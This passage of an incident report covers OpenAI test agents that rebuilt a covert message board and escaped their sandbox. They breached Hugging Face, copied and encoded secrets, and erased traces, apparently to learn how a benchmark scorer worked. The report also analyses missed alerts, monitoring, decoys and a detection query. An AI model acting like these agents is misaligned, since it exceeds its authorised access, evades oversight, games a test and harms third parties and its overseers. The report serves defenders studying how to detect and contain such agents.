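Rebuilding the store deleted the notes but did not stop agents from leaving new ones. The rebuilt version came online early on 6 July. About 63 hours later, agents had started a new board, using folder names instead of files. An agent could post on it with just the permissions it needed to install software.

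The best count of what followed is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the main board began on the evening of 8 July and attracted more than 50 agents within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 570 an hour. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

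Growing from one agent to 50 takes between five and six doublings, so the loop's gain was well above 1 at first. Growing from 50 to 1,200 took only about four and a half doublings over five days. Part of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, which gave the board new readers.

Most of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Agents were also more likely to join if they had a larger budget for reasoning. OpenAI had given some agents a far larger budget than its customers can use, because it wanted to measure the agents' maximum ability. A smaller budget would have weakened the loop but might have made the models look less capable. Removing the impossible tasks would have avoided that problem,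 although it can be hard to tell which tasks are impossible.

The board also affected agents more slowly, through training. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, so deleting the old notes could not remove what the model had already learned. Agents running that model built the second board. In earlier training runs, agents had sometimes received rewards after using forbidden means to complete a task. OpenAI's later review of one run found that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as training continued. Unauthorised messages between agents became more serious, though not much more frequent.

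On 19 July, agents running a different model found files left in the store from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then disabled 311 of the store's repositories that agents had used for messages, and later removed the store from that research environment.

A query on the store's access log could look for this kind of loop:

```
for each file or folder that an agent created in the store:
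    if it matches no known package
       and agents from 3 or more other runs have opened or listed it:
        alert a person
```

The query works only if each request can be traced to a run. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential, so the credential could not show which run had sent a request. It also helped agents gain administrator access in June. OpenAI removed it from new workloads after the outage, but by then agents had been using it to exchange notes for nearly two months.

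### The alert that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face had better signals about the break-in than OpenAI did. Several of its security tools detected parts of the break-in, and a language model separated the signals of real threats from everyday noise. Hugging Face detected the compromise by correlating these signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Later accounts disagree about what went wrong after that. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the failure to signals not being correlated. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the tools did correlate the signals but gave the alert too low a priority to page the on-call team. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agree with Hatagale.

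Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Hatagale's version. It credits correlation and lists a change to alerting among the fixes, so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. noze's account is also closer to this version than it first appears, because it describes the problem as an alert whose priority stayed too low.

The missed page mattered because the attack was fast and happened on a weekend. The first agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. If nobody reads a dashboard alert until Monday morning, it is too late to stop an attack this fast. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

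Other warning signs could have been caught without correlating events. Kaspersky reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked many requests over several days without anyone reacting, and that the agents used a single key to register 181 devices on its private network without triggering an alert. An alert set at, say, ten new devices per key per day would have caught this easily. OpenNMS (2026) likewise argues that the data was available, but that someone had to turn it into an alarm and send it where people would see it. Kaspersky and OpenNMS both sell security or monitoring products, but this argument is as much about configuring existing tools as about buying new ones.

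A threshold would not have caught everything. Rob Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem, says in a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, that each of the agents' early probes was too weak to trigger escalation. Risk scores like Canale's can combine such signals, but the final score must also determine whether the system pages somebody.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

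Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze lists them by day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up outside |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and gaining wider access |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring its internal network and source code |
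| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

The campaign lasted four and a half days, but only about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its report to make this clear.

Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. The agents had used a third party's machine as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. It then matched those logs to its own, according to the extract from its timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real number was probably higher. If the agents had deleted the logs on that machine, the reconstruction would have been much less complete.

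Most of the actions failed, which made the important ones hard to find. Hatagale counts 56 actions that sent data out, or 0.3% of the total. An investigator who read 100 actions chosen at random would have had a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them. The agents had also encoded much of their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding.

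Hugging Face used language models for this work, but the first ones it tried refused. tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because both might submit the same malicious code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

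Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The company stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A provider that lifted them for anyone who claimed to be an investigator would help attackers too. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Lee gives the same advice, and thinks a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is not an adequate backup.

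Even with a model's help, Hugging Face could not always identify the code it found on its machines. Fragments of benchmark code looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to Lee, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to identify every fragment.

The two companies' logs also led to different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers the scorer checked for, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI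 had never implemented that check.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in credits for running models, which would be roughly $300 per transcript if they had spent it all on reading those transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data left out a small part of the activity, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages.

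The logs also contain some evidence that the agents were not trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent the cloud provider a potentially destructive command, they used an option that only simulates it. During the attack, however, staff had to assume that the next command might be real.

### Faster alerts and shutdowns

OpenAI has since announced changes to monitoring and response, in addition to the measures described earlier. All its research environments will have a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, network traffic and administrative actions. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that trigger an alert when accessed.

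OpenAI now uses models to review agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and aims to cover every workload that has tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes after the system identifies worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can stop the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

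Under these deadlines, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, staff would have paused the test by 13:03 on 19 July, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed of notification. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff knew the alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run. Pausing it would not have prevented the break-in by itself, because the July attack came from later runs, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate the board before starting them.

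OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this judgement after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The agents described their attempts at deception openly in their reasoning, which would have made them easier to catch. In one of Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, a model's reasoning misled the monitor.

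OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate with the claim. In this test, false alarms might have been manageable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. If there were 30,000 agents, a detector that caught 99% of those 1,200 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have raised about 1,190 real alerts and 290 false ones. The share of agents that misbehave is probably much lower across all of OpenAI's training and testing, so a larger share of alerts would be false.

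A simpler alarm, triggered by any outside connection from a test that should have had none, could have given more warning without needing a model to interpret the agents' reasoning. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, just over three days before they first obtained data from a Hugging Face machine. Their traffic went through the package store, so the alarm would have had to cover the store's connections as well as the sandboxes' own.

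Lee's summary also recommends decoys, because agents cannot easily tell them from real systems. Some decoys can also interrupt an attack. In tests that tl;dr sec describes, the security company Tracebit planted fake secrets whose text was designed to trigger an attacking model's safety refusals. Across 152 simulated attacks with five models, a single decoy reduced the share of attacks that gained administrator access from 57% to 5%, and reading the decoy also raised an alert. Such decoys might have been less likely to stop OpenAI's agents, whose safeguards were partly switched off, but the alert would not have depended on those safeguards.

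### A new threat or an ordinary failure?

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It argues that companies should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that human attention limits how many approaches an attacker can try. It says groups of agents can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, and it expects criminals and other attackers to use such groups deliberately.

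Many security engineers see more familiar problems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds the speed and autonomy new, but not the methods. Kaspersky makes a similar point and treats the ignored alerts as a classic mistake. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* treats the incident as a reminder that containers are weak barriers. noze emphasises three configuration errors, one of which made a single stolen credential enough to control several groups of machines.

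The evidence on detection supports the engineers' view. OpenAI's staff had a correct explanation of the port sweep two weeks before the break-in, and Hugging Face's tools had flagged the compromise. At both companies, the main problem was that this information did not reach people who would act on it. A better detector would not have fixed that, and a human intruder could have benefited from the same failures.

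OpenAI's argument is stronger on confinement. Its agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store, so the claim that they used nothing new could only be true of their methods inside Hugging Face. Security planners also don't ordinarily expect agents in hundreds of separate test runs to organise themselves, or to rebuild their means of communication within days of losing it. OpenAI says such behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It now plans to define which behaviours, including unauthorised coordination between runs, require escalation, and who can order a shutdown.

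Hugging Face's conclusion, quoted in Willison (2026), combines the two views: "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A human attacker could have found the same flaws but would have tried far fewer routes in a weekend. A company might once have left configuration errors for next month, but they can now matter within hours.

The two views lead to different priorities. If the failure was ordinary, better isolation and alerting should prevent most repeats. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, doubts that secure test environments alone will be enough and calls the incident a major warning shot, possibly the last one.

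One incident is not enough to show how often agents will behave this way. Dubach notes that the test combined highly capable models with reduced safeguards, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its public products made agents at least 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Those experiments used the same benchmark as the incident, so they do not show how well the protection works on other tasks.
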